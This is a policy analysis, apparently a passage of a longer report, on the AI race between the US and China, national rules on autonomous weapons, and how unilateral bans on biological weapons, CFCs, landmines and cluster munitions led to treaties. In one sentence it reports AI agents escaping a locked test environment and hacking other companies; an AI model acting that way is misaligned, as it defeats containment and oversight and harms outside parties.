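The blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for this change to happen. The chance must exceed 50% if the catastrophe would be as bad as winning is good, but only 10% if it would be nine times as bad. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also treats the race to superintelligence as an assurance game.

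American officials usually argue as if the game were a prisoner's dilemma. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump said in September 2026 (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said the same month that a moratorium would lose the United States its edge over China. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks put that edge at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Trump's position is consistent with his beliefs, since he has also said that robots will not take over the world, and if the shared harm is close to zero, hurrying is the better choice whatever China does.

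AI firms have an interest in this argument because it discourages regulation. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). The firms' interest is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't make the argument false.

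Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts much of Grace's worry about losing control of AI, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants to slow down, with outside checks and an attempt at coordination with China. This fits an assurance game in which giving up alone is a disaster. If the payoff for giving up alone were −7 instead of 0, a country would need to be 90% sure of its rival, not 67%. When inspection is weak, fear of defeat can lead both countries to keep the uses, as in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the game is still an assurance game. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* predicts that states will race even when catastrophe is likely because they consider the loss of sovereignty worse.

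Grace's position fits the assurance game or, in its stronger form, the reactor table. She suggested that moving slowly might be the best choice even for an individual acting alone. This would be true if sprinting were likely enough to break the ice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find both patterns in a model where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In some cases in the model, a country well ahead does best to pause even if its rival keeps racing. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level, so the size of the American lead matters to the argument.

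### What evidence would settle it?

One thing to measure is how much a lead is worth. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities matter, how long a lead lasts and how a slightly better model leads to military dominance. If the second country catches up within months and loses little in the meantime, *A* − *B* is small and the prisoner's dilemma is less plausible. If a short lead brings a lasting military advantage, that would support the officials' view.

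Another factor is how much harm comes back to the country that takes the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Axios reports. More incidents like this, especially ones that developers could not contain, would support Grace's position. Years of increasingly capable systems without such incidents would support Trump's.

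The most direct test is how a rival responds when it can verify that the other side has held back, but there is little evidence on this so far. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. Still, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Talks may build some trust, which would matter in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

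Grace's argument is weaker for autonomous weapons than for superintelligence. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, points out that a weapon mainly harms the adversary, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten its developer too. If a drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the victims will usually be on the enemy's side, so the army that sent it has less reason to stop. This makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely, unless armies come to fear that such weapons will hit their own troops or turn a border incident into a war before anyone can intervene.

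## What limits have countries placed on their own autonomous weapons?

No country with a serious autonomous weapons programme has given up autonomous weapons. Most governments that call for a ban have no such programme, and few of them have written a ban into their own law. The United States has published the most detailed rules, which set out how officials approve autonomous weapons but don't forbid any.

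The table shows what eight governments have ruled out. None of the entries is a national law that forbids an army to use an autonomous weapon.

| Country | What it rules out | Who would be bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No weapon outright, though many need senior approval | Its own forces | Policy |
| United Kingdom | Weapons that choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate" human involvement | Its own forces | Policy |
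| Belgium | Fully autonomous weapons | Its own forces | Resolution of parliament, not binding |
| Austria | Weapons without meaningful human control | Members of a future treaty | Negotiating position |
| China | Use of weapons that fit a very narrow definition | Members of a future treaty | Negotiating position |
| Russia | Nothing beyond the existing laws of war | – | Negotiating position |
| Israel | Nothing beyond the existing laws of war | – | Negotiating position |
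| Ukraine | Nothing beyond the existing laws of war | – | No specific rule |

### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects its own targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person watches and can stop an attack.

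The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and that the government deliberately left "appropriate" flexible. A commander who is confident that a stretch of sea holds only enemy warships could meet the standard by releasing a weapon to hunt there for an hour, without seeing any of the targets.

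The weapon must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get instructions from the operator.

Most new US autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval on top of the usual tests and legal checks. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. Before the forces receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. If its software, mission or intended targets later change substantially, it must go through both rounds again. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both rounds for an "urgent military need".

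Several kinds of weapon are exempt. The main exemption covers supervised weapons that defend a base, or a crewed ship or vehicle, from attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle one by one, provided the weapons fire at equipment and not at people. The 2023 version added supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. The analyst Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons.

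It is hard to tell how much the review has limited the development of autonomous weapons. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The prospect of review may have discouraged proposals, or the armed services may have had nothing ready to propose or wanted only weapons that were exempt. The Pentagon has disclosed little since then. Congress may know more than the public, because one law requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of such weapons until 2029, and another requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

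The Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the loop for every critical decision, though officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the directive maintains this. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

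American practice seems more cautious than the directive requires. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security, finds no report that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon that works without any human control, though the Pentagon has never expressly denied fielding one. Its example is the Altius, a drone that can find and track targets by itself. The chief executive of Anduril, the American company that makes the drone, said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks. The army is showing restraint but hasn't given anything up, because it could change this procedure without buying a new drone or telling anyone.

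### Trump's order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

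The memorandum gives little indication of what should change. The new version has to respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy. Under that policy, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while also making sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. The policy also bars suppliers from keeping the ability to switch off or restrict AI that the forces depend on. This ban followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons.

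The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No announcement or press report of a new directive had appeared by early December, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public version. Trump ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so part of the policy may stay secret. The Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, but it doesn't have to publish that notice.

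### What Congress might put into law

One defence secretary can rewrite the current policy in 90 days, which makes it a weak commitment, and some senators want a stronger one. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the yearly defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules would turn the existing review into law and explain in more detail what human judgment involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record which targets it chose and why. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses.

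The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. It also assigns much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had asked to cut by two-thirds. If both proposals went through, that office would have to run more tests with far fewer people.

The draft would also forbid some uses of AI. The armed forces could not use it to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, NOTUS reports. Nor could they use AI or autonomous systems to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The nuclear ban would count as giving up a high-risk AI use, by law and for a stated purpose. The United States would lose little by it, since no major power has said it wants the capability, and Presidents Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that people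 should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The draft would not stop the Pentagon from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban.

The House of Representatives' version leaves more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had not gone beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still have to agree on one text.

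### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising itself to use more unmanned weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. He said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt quickly, and that the command would bring buying and fighting together (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and for the command to start work by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

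The name of the Pentagon's command overstates the autonomy in the plan, because most of today's military drones still have pilots. The command could still make autonomous weapons harder to give up later, because its officers and suppliers will have reasons to defend them. The Pentagon is also creating new career paths for "autonomous warfighters". Italy had the opposite problem with nuclear power, which it struggled to return to partly because its specialists and its regulator had gone.

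### Countries that want a ban

The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries that have called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Austria, among the most active, joined Brazil and Chile in 2018 in proposing a binding treaty to guarantee meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. At a conference Austria hosted in Vienna in April 2024, its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, said his generation was facing its "Oppenheimer moment", a reference to the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb.

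Austria wants a rule on autonomous weapons that binds every country. As far as is publicly known, it has not passed a law forbidding its own army to field them, and it has no significant programme to stop. With nuclear power, by contrast, it gave up a finished plant. Austria is also neutral and has no hostile neighbour, so it would lose little by acting alone. Its example is therefore very weak evidence of what Poland or South Korea could safely do.

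In 2018, the lower house of Belgium's parliament adopted a resolution asking the government to support an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and to make sure that Belgian forces never use them. This came close to giving up the weapons, but the resolution had no legal force, unlike the statutes Belgium had passed against landmines and cluster munitions. The government didn't fully adopt the position either, and Belgium wasn't among the countries that Human Rights Watch listed in 2020 as having called for a ban.

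The European Union has one legal limit, which applies to funding. Its 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, bars the fund from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. The exclusion doesn't apply to early-warning systems or defensive countermeasures, and member states can still develop the excluded weapons with their own money.

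### China's narrow ban

In April 2018 China told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it soon made clear that the ban would not cover developing them. The analyst Elsa Kania pointed out in the online journal Lawfare that the Chinese air force published plans for a contest in autonomous drone swarms on the day China announced its support.

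The definition matters more than the announcement. In a paper for the same talks, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and can develop beyond what people expect.

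Few armies would want a weapon like that. The definition would exclude an attack drone that picks out tanks by itself but has an off switch, as well as one that only attacks vehicles. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the proposal would add little to them. In 2022 China restated its view, dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have the five characteristics, and acceptable ones, which countries may develop and use under the ordinary laws of war.

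A ban on use alone would also let countries build and store the weapons, so each would have to trust its rivals not to use them in a war.

### Britain, Russia and Israel

The British government has often said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. For some years this ruled out very little, because a 2017 British military doctrine defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no machine at the time could do. A 2022 policy statement is more useful because it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, though the Ministry of Defence decides what the context requires. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government refused.

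Russia opposes new binding rules and says the existing laws of war are enough. In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, it argued that autonomous weapons could reduce mistakes caused by an operator's errors or mental state. Russia has also proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that covers unmanned systems "other than ordnance". Read literally, this might exclude drones that destroy themselves when they hit their targets, since those drones are themselves munitions. They are the autonomous weapons that have attracted the most attention in Ukraine.

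Israel also opposes a treaty, and its diplomats have suggested that autonomous weapons might comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. Israel has more experience with such weapons than most countries. Its Harpy drone has been able to search for enemy radars and destroy them without an operator since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Radars are easy to recognise because they emit signals and few civilian objects resemble them. The Harpy is decent evidence that a narrow form of autonomy can be useful for decades, but it doesn't show that software can recognise a person as a combatant.

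### What has happened in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones with some autonomy, and there are a few reports of drones that chose their own targets. In October 2023 New Scientist, citing their manufacturer, reported that Ukrainian drones had carried out small-scale attacks without human oversight. Ukrainian intelligence described a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025 as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

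More often, a person chooses the target and software takes over for the last part of the flight. When Ukrainian drones struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators selected the targets, and the drones could continue if they lost the radio signal. Kateryna Bondar, writing for CSIS in March 2025, estimated that this kind of guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. She found that people still made the critical decisions.

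The reports of full autonomy are hard to check. The claim about Ukrainian weapons came from a manufacturer with a product to sell, and the claim about Russian weapons came from Ukrainian intelligence. Even an expert who has the wreckage can establish only what a drone was able to do, not whether an operator picked the target. The same problem arose in Libya, where, according to a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, Turkish-made drones attacked retreating fighters during the civil war without a data link to an operator. Some analysts took this as the first use of an autonomous weapon, but the manufacturer disputed it.

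Ukraine's government has not promised to give up fully autonomous weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". A country fighting an invasion by a larger army has more reason than most to take that step, and Russia had shown no sign that it would give up such weapons if Ukraine did.

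### Why governments keep the option

Governments cite jamming, speed and their adversaries' actions as the three main reasons for keeping autonomous weapons. Jamming is the most practical reason. An army can block the radio link between a pilot and a drone, but a drone that can finish its mission without the link keeps working. This benefit depends on whether the enemy can jam, not on whether it has autonomous weapons too, so a ban that both sides obeyed would still leave each with a reason to cheat. One partial substitute, used in Ukraine, is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, but the cable limits its range.

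Speed matters mostly because the other side is fast, so on this point a mutual ban could leave both sides better off. The exception is shooting down ordinary missiles, which the American exemptions already allow.

Faster targeting can also weaken a limit even when the rules stay the same. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not amount to control when AI finds and recommends targets faster than people can check them. An officer who has ten seconds for each target will mostly accept what the software proposes. Human approval doesn't always catch bad information either. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data listed it as a military site. So a country that bans autonomous weapons but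 automates the steps before the strike may have given up less than it appears.

The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A government that means this should be willing to refrain from developing them as long as its competitors also refrain. But this is hard to verify, and reports from Ukraine already give Washington grounds to say that competitors are developing them. Trump's memorandum states as fact that competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing because American forces will have to respond to it.

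The US government also argues, as in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by striking more accurately. If they did, giving them up would mean more civilian deaths, whatever rivals did. The argument may hold for a missile that steers away from a bus at the last moment. There is no public evidence yet that it holds for weapons that choose among people, and armies have little incentive to publish their mistakes.

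American critics of a hasty revision have mostly appealed to the safety of American troops. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump's order that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire (Gallego (2026)). He added that an enemy might trick hastily fielded weapons into hitting an ally's civilians so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. Horowitz worries less about the revision because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Both give a reason for restraint that holds even if China and Russia show none. But it is a reason to delay unreliable weapons, so it weakens as the software improves.

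## Can one country's ban lead to a treaty?

A government that gives up a weapon while its rivals keep it will usually want them to follow, and a treaty is the firmest way to bind them. Four well-known treaties came after at least one country had already given something up. In each case other things happened in between, so the order of events doesn't prove that the national ban led to the treaty.

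| Technology | Early national ban | Treaty signed | What happened in between | Who led the talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | United States, November 1969 | April 1972 | The Soviet Union stopped insisting on a joint ban with chemical weapons | United States and Soviet Union |
| CFCs in spray cans | Sweden and United States, early 1978 | September 1987 | Scientists found the Antarctic ozone hole | Mainly the United States |
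| Anti-personnel landmines | Belgium, March 1995 | December 1997 | UN talks failed to agree on a ban | Canada |
| Cluster munitions | Belgium, February 2006 | December 2008 | Israel used them heavily in Lebanon, and UN talks failed again | Norway |

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare and limited the American programme to defensive research, such as immunisation. He asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return, and by 1972 the United States had destroyed its stocks.

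Nixon treated chemical weapons differently, promising only not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a history published with the treaty text, explains that many countries kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them, and would not give them up unless they were assured that everyone else had. Biological weapons raised fewer such problems. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it could give up biological ones whatever its rivals did.

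Nixon may have hoped to influence other countries from the start. The book review *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would use germs as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb. By renouncing germ weapons, Nixon could imply that they had little military value, although secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale.

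Britain first proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1969, four months before Nixon renounced the weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons. After Nixon's announcement, Canada, Sweden and Britain declared that they had no biological weapons and would not make any, but the Soviet Union held to its position until March 1971. By August, the two superpowers had submitted identical drafts, which left out the on-site inspections and the ban on research that Britain had proposed. The American renunciation probably made agreement easier, because the United States no longer had a programme to protect and could accept a treaty without inspections.

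That omission suited the Soviet Union, which was preparing to cheat. At the end of 1971 its leaders approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 written testimony for the US Congress. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, some of which could make thousands of tonnes of agents within a year of an order. After the head of one laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, kept denying the programme to American and British leaders. Russia admitted to it only in 1992. When Leitenberg testified, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors.

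From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American weapons research, and for more than a year after Nixon's announcement a double agent continued to report that the United States had a secret biological programme. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, this may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. In his testimony two years after the book, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to cheat. If he is right, a more honest American renunciation would not have stopped the Soviet leaders from expanding their programme.

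The Soviet violation threatened American allies more than the United States. The delivery systems that Soviet forces had could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China. The United States could accept the risk of being wrong about Soviet compliance partly because others would have suffered most.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic gases used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. American companies began to drop them from spray cans before the government acted, starting with the consumer goods firm Johnson Wax in 1975. CFC releases from American aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973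 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

Sweden announced its ban on CFC aerosols in January 1978, and Canada, Norway and Denmark soon did the same, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018). The United States followed in March with a ban that began to take effect that October, eight months before Sweden's, and exempted some medical and industrial sprays.

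European governments did not copy the American ban. The European Community set limits on CFCs in 1980, but its chemical companies went on selling them for spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that DuPont, the largest producer, and other American firms lost 20% of the world market because the United States acted alone. That loss was largely due to a fall in American demand rather than leakage. CFCs cost so much to ship, relative to their price, that companies made them near their customers, and American customers had mostly switched to other propellants and pumps instead of importing CFCs. World production stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983.

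The aerosol bans did not lead directly to a treaty. In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its rules to other uses, but newer studies predicted less damage to the ozone layer, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, then stopped. Meanwhile, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam cancelled out the reductions from the aerosol bans.

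The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue. DuPont's managers expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first, and in September 1986 DuPont supported a worldwide limit, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It also had a commercial reason. The substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as the most common CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained freely available. CFCs earned little, partly because the aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity. A global limit would create a market for products that only a few large companies knew how to make.

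DuPont did not want another American ban without a treaty. According to the critical account *Du Pont*, the company told Congress in 1987 that no crisis demanded "unilateral regulation". Maxwell and Briscoe write that its support for the treaty depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it. The fear of a second national ban therefore did more than the first ban to persuade DuPont to support international rules.

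The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required its members to halve their production and imports of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*, 1993). It also barred them from importing CFCs from countries that stayed outside, and provided for later restrictions on products containing them. While the protocol had few members, staying out cost a country little and might win it customers. As more countries joined, it lost more export markets and had less to gain from keeping CFCs.

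In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to set up a fund for developing countries, where CFC use was growing quickly. All 197 countries eventually joined, and output of the controlled chemicals fell from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 in 2010, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

Some accounts give technology more credit. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives made political action easier long before 1987. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that governments could tighten the treaty only as quickly as companies found replacements. The national bans could still have played a role, since the threat to aerosols was one reason for the search for replacements. But that research stalled when the threat of further regulation receded, and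 only the discovery of the ozone hole restarted it.

### Belgium's landmine law

Anti-personnel mines injured or killed an estimated 26,000 people a year in the 1990s, about half of them children, according to Petrova's (2025) *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, a course for the EU's disarmament network. The simplest mines cost about three dollars and stay dangerous for decades. In October 1992 the United States suspended exports of mines, and six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. In March 1995 Belgium became the first country to pass a law banning the use, production, purchase, sale and transfer of mines.

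Campaigners first sought a worldwide ban on anti-personnel mines through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 the CCW adopted tighter rules on mines but not a ban. Canada had suspended its own use and production that January, and in October it invited governments to Ottawa and proposed negotiating a complete ban outside the CCW. Austria, Belgium and Norway each hosted a round of talks in 1997. That December, 122 countries signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

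Norway's parliament, Switzerland and Canada all came out for a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines within eight months of the Belgian law. The same campaign was lobbying all four countries, and the heads of the Red Cross and the United Nations had already called for a ban in 1994, so the law and the treaty probably both resulted from that campaign, rather than the law leading to the treaty. Belgium helped by showing that a NATO member could pass such a law, but if Canada had not decided to leave the negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the weaker rules of 1996 might have been the only result.

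### Belgium again, then Norway

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, of which 5% to 40% fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. Belgium's upper house voted to ban the weapons in July 2005 and its lower house followed in February 2006, although at least one Belgian company made them (JURIST's *Belgium first country to ban cluster bombs*). The law passed despite lobbying by arms companies and surprised many people who had thought a ban impossible, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Belgium joins nations leading cluster bomb ban* (2009).

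Belgium can fairly claim a leading role in drafting the landmine treaty, but its claim to the same role in the cluster munitions treaty is weaker. *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation*, published by its foreign ministry, makes both claims. *Banning Evil* (Garcia 2012) finds that Belgium led neither the CCW talks on cluster munitions nor the negotiations that replaced them, though its law encouraged Norway to act. Garcia's account is more convincing because neither she nor Petrova lists Belgium among the countries that ran the process, and 25 other countries ratified the cluster munitions treaty before Belgium did.

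Norway had more to give up. According to Garcia, cluster munitions made up 40% of its arsenal, and their small bombs had an official failure rate below 1%. The government that took office in 2005 had already adopted a policy of banning them, and in 2006 it suspended their use pending further tests. That summer, Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon during its war with Hezbollah. A 2007 report on a modern type used there found that close to 10% of its bombs had failed, compared with a claimed rate of 1–2%. This undermined the case for exempting newer models.

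In November 2006, CCW members failed to agree even to start negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions. Norway immediately invited governments to Oslo, where 46 of them committed to a treaty in February 2007, and 107 adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Australia had hoped to keep their newer models. But they had accepted the principle that weapons causing unacceptable harm to civilians should be banned, and Petrova thinks this trapped them into giving up every type they owned. Finland, which had supported the treaty, backed out because it feared a Russian attack.

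Norway suspended its use about three months after the Belgian vote, so the timing fits Garcia's claim. But Norway's policy dated from the previous year, and the war in Lebanon and the failure of the CCW would probably have prompted it to act anyway. The Belgian law seems only to have made Norway's decision easier.

### How a national ban spreads

A country that gives something up can show others that they would manage without it. This worked best for spray cans, because the new propellants and pumps were so much like the old cans to use that the EPA told shoppers they might not notice a difference. Belgium's bans on landmines and cluster munitions showed less, since Belgium had allies on every border and nobody was likely to invade. But a rival may not follow the example, as when the Soviet Union saw the United States give up biological weapons and built more.

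A national law also gives campaigners a precedent. The Ottawa treaty forbids almost all the acts that Belgium's 1995 law did, but any lawyer drafting a ban would have produced a similar list. The borrowing between treaty campaigns is clearer, since the cluster munitions campaign reused the landmine campaign's methods and arguments. More important, once some countries had banned mines, governments that wanted to keep them had to explain why the weapons were indispensable.

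Giving up a weapon first also makes a country a more credible sponsor of a treaty. Canada and Norway both suspended their own use before asking anyone else to sign. Other countries may suspect that a sponsor that still has the weapon mainly wants to disarm them, and a sponsor that never had it can't show that giving it up is bearable.

Domestic companies can also come to support a treaty, but only the ozone case shows this clearly. DuPont could sell the replacement, and it feared that American rules would bind it but not its competitors. Belgium's arms companies had no replacement to sell, so they lobbied against the law. A company that loses its home market may ask for the same rule abroad or for repeal at home, probably depending on whether it has something else to sell.

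### Austria's vote and the missing treaty

Austria voted against nuclear power in 1978, but no treaty against reactors followed. Its diplomats were not the reason. They hosted the first round of talks on the landmine treaty, and Austria banned cluster munitions in January 2008, before the Dublin conference. In December 2014 it called on other governments to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, which helped to bring about a 2017 treaty banning them. That treaty passed with 122 votes, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

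Nuclear power was harder to ban than landmines or CFCs because many governments valued it and had no cheap replacement. Landmines maimed thousands of people every year, whereas serious reactor accidents are rare. No large company expected to profit from closing the world's reactors, as DuPont did from the end of CFCs. International law also supported nuclear power, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Austria had shown only that a country with plenty of hydropower could manage without reactors.

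### What would a national AI ban need?

In all four successful cases, the countries that acted early could do so without giving up much. The United States had other ways to deter an attack, manufacturers could use other propellants in spray cans, and Belgium, Canada and Norway had allies. In each case, a government was also willing to organise the negotiations, though for landmines and cluster munitions it was not the government of the country that had passed the first law.

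These four cases can show how a national ban helps bring about a treaty, but not how often it does, because they are famous for ending in treaties. If fifty national bans had led to four treaties, anyone who studied only those four would find an early ban every time. The failures are harder to find because few people write about treaties that were never made. For example, dozens of countries have banned the cloning of human babies, but in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration on cloning.

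A country that wanted to start a treaty on autonomous weapons could build on the landmine treaty. It bans mines that go off because a person is present, near or touching them, but allows the same explosive if a soldier has to set it off. By September 2024, 164 countries had therefore accepted a rule against letting a simple device determine when a person is struck, though a few European members have since withdrawn. A national law against weapons that select people as targets would extend that rule to software, but would not cover weapons that attack only radars, missiles or tanks.

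The cluster munitions treaty would help opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons. It exempts weapons that contain fewer than ten small bombs if each one weighs more than four kilograms, detects and attacks a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Its drafters treated a sensor that finds the target as a protection for civilians, and an army could make the same argument for an autonomous drone.

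Evidence of harm would also be harder to collect. Landmine campaigners could count amputees and show which type of mine had injured them, whereas the reports of autonomous attacks in Ukraine and Libya remain unconfirmed. A campaign might have to rely on leaked records or an accident that an army admits to.

Supporters would also have to choose where to negotiate. Governments are discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions but agreed in 1995 to prohibit lasers designed to blind people. Negotiating elsewhere would let willing countries write a stricter treaty sooner, probably without the United States, Russia or China.

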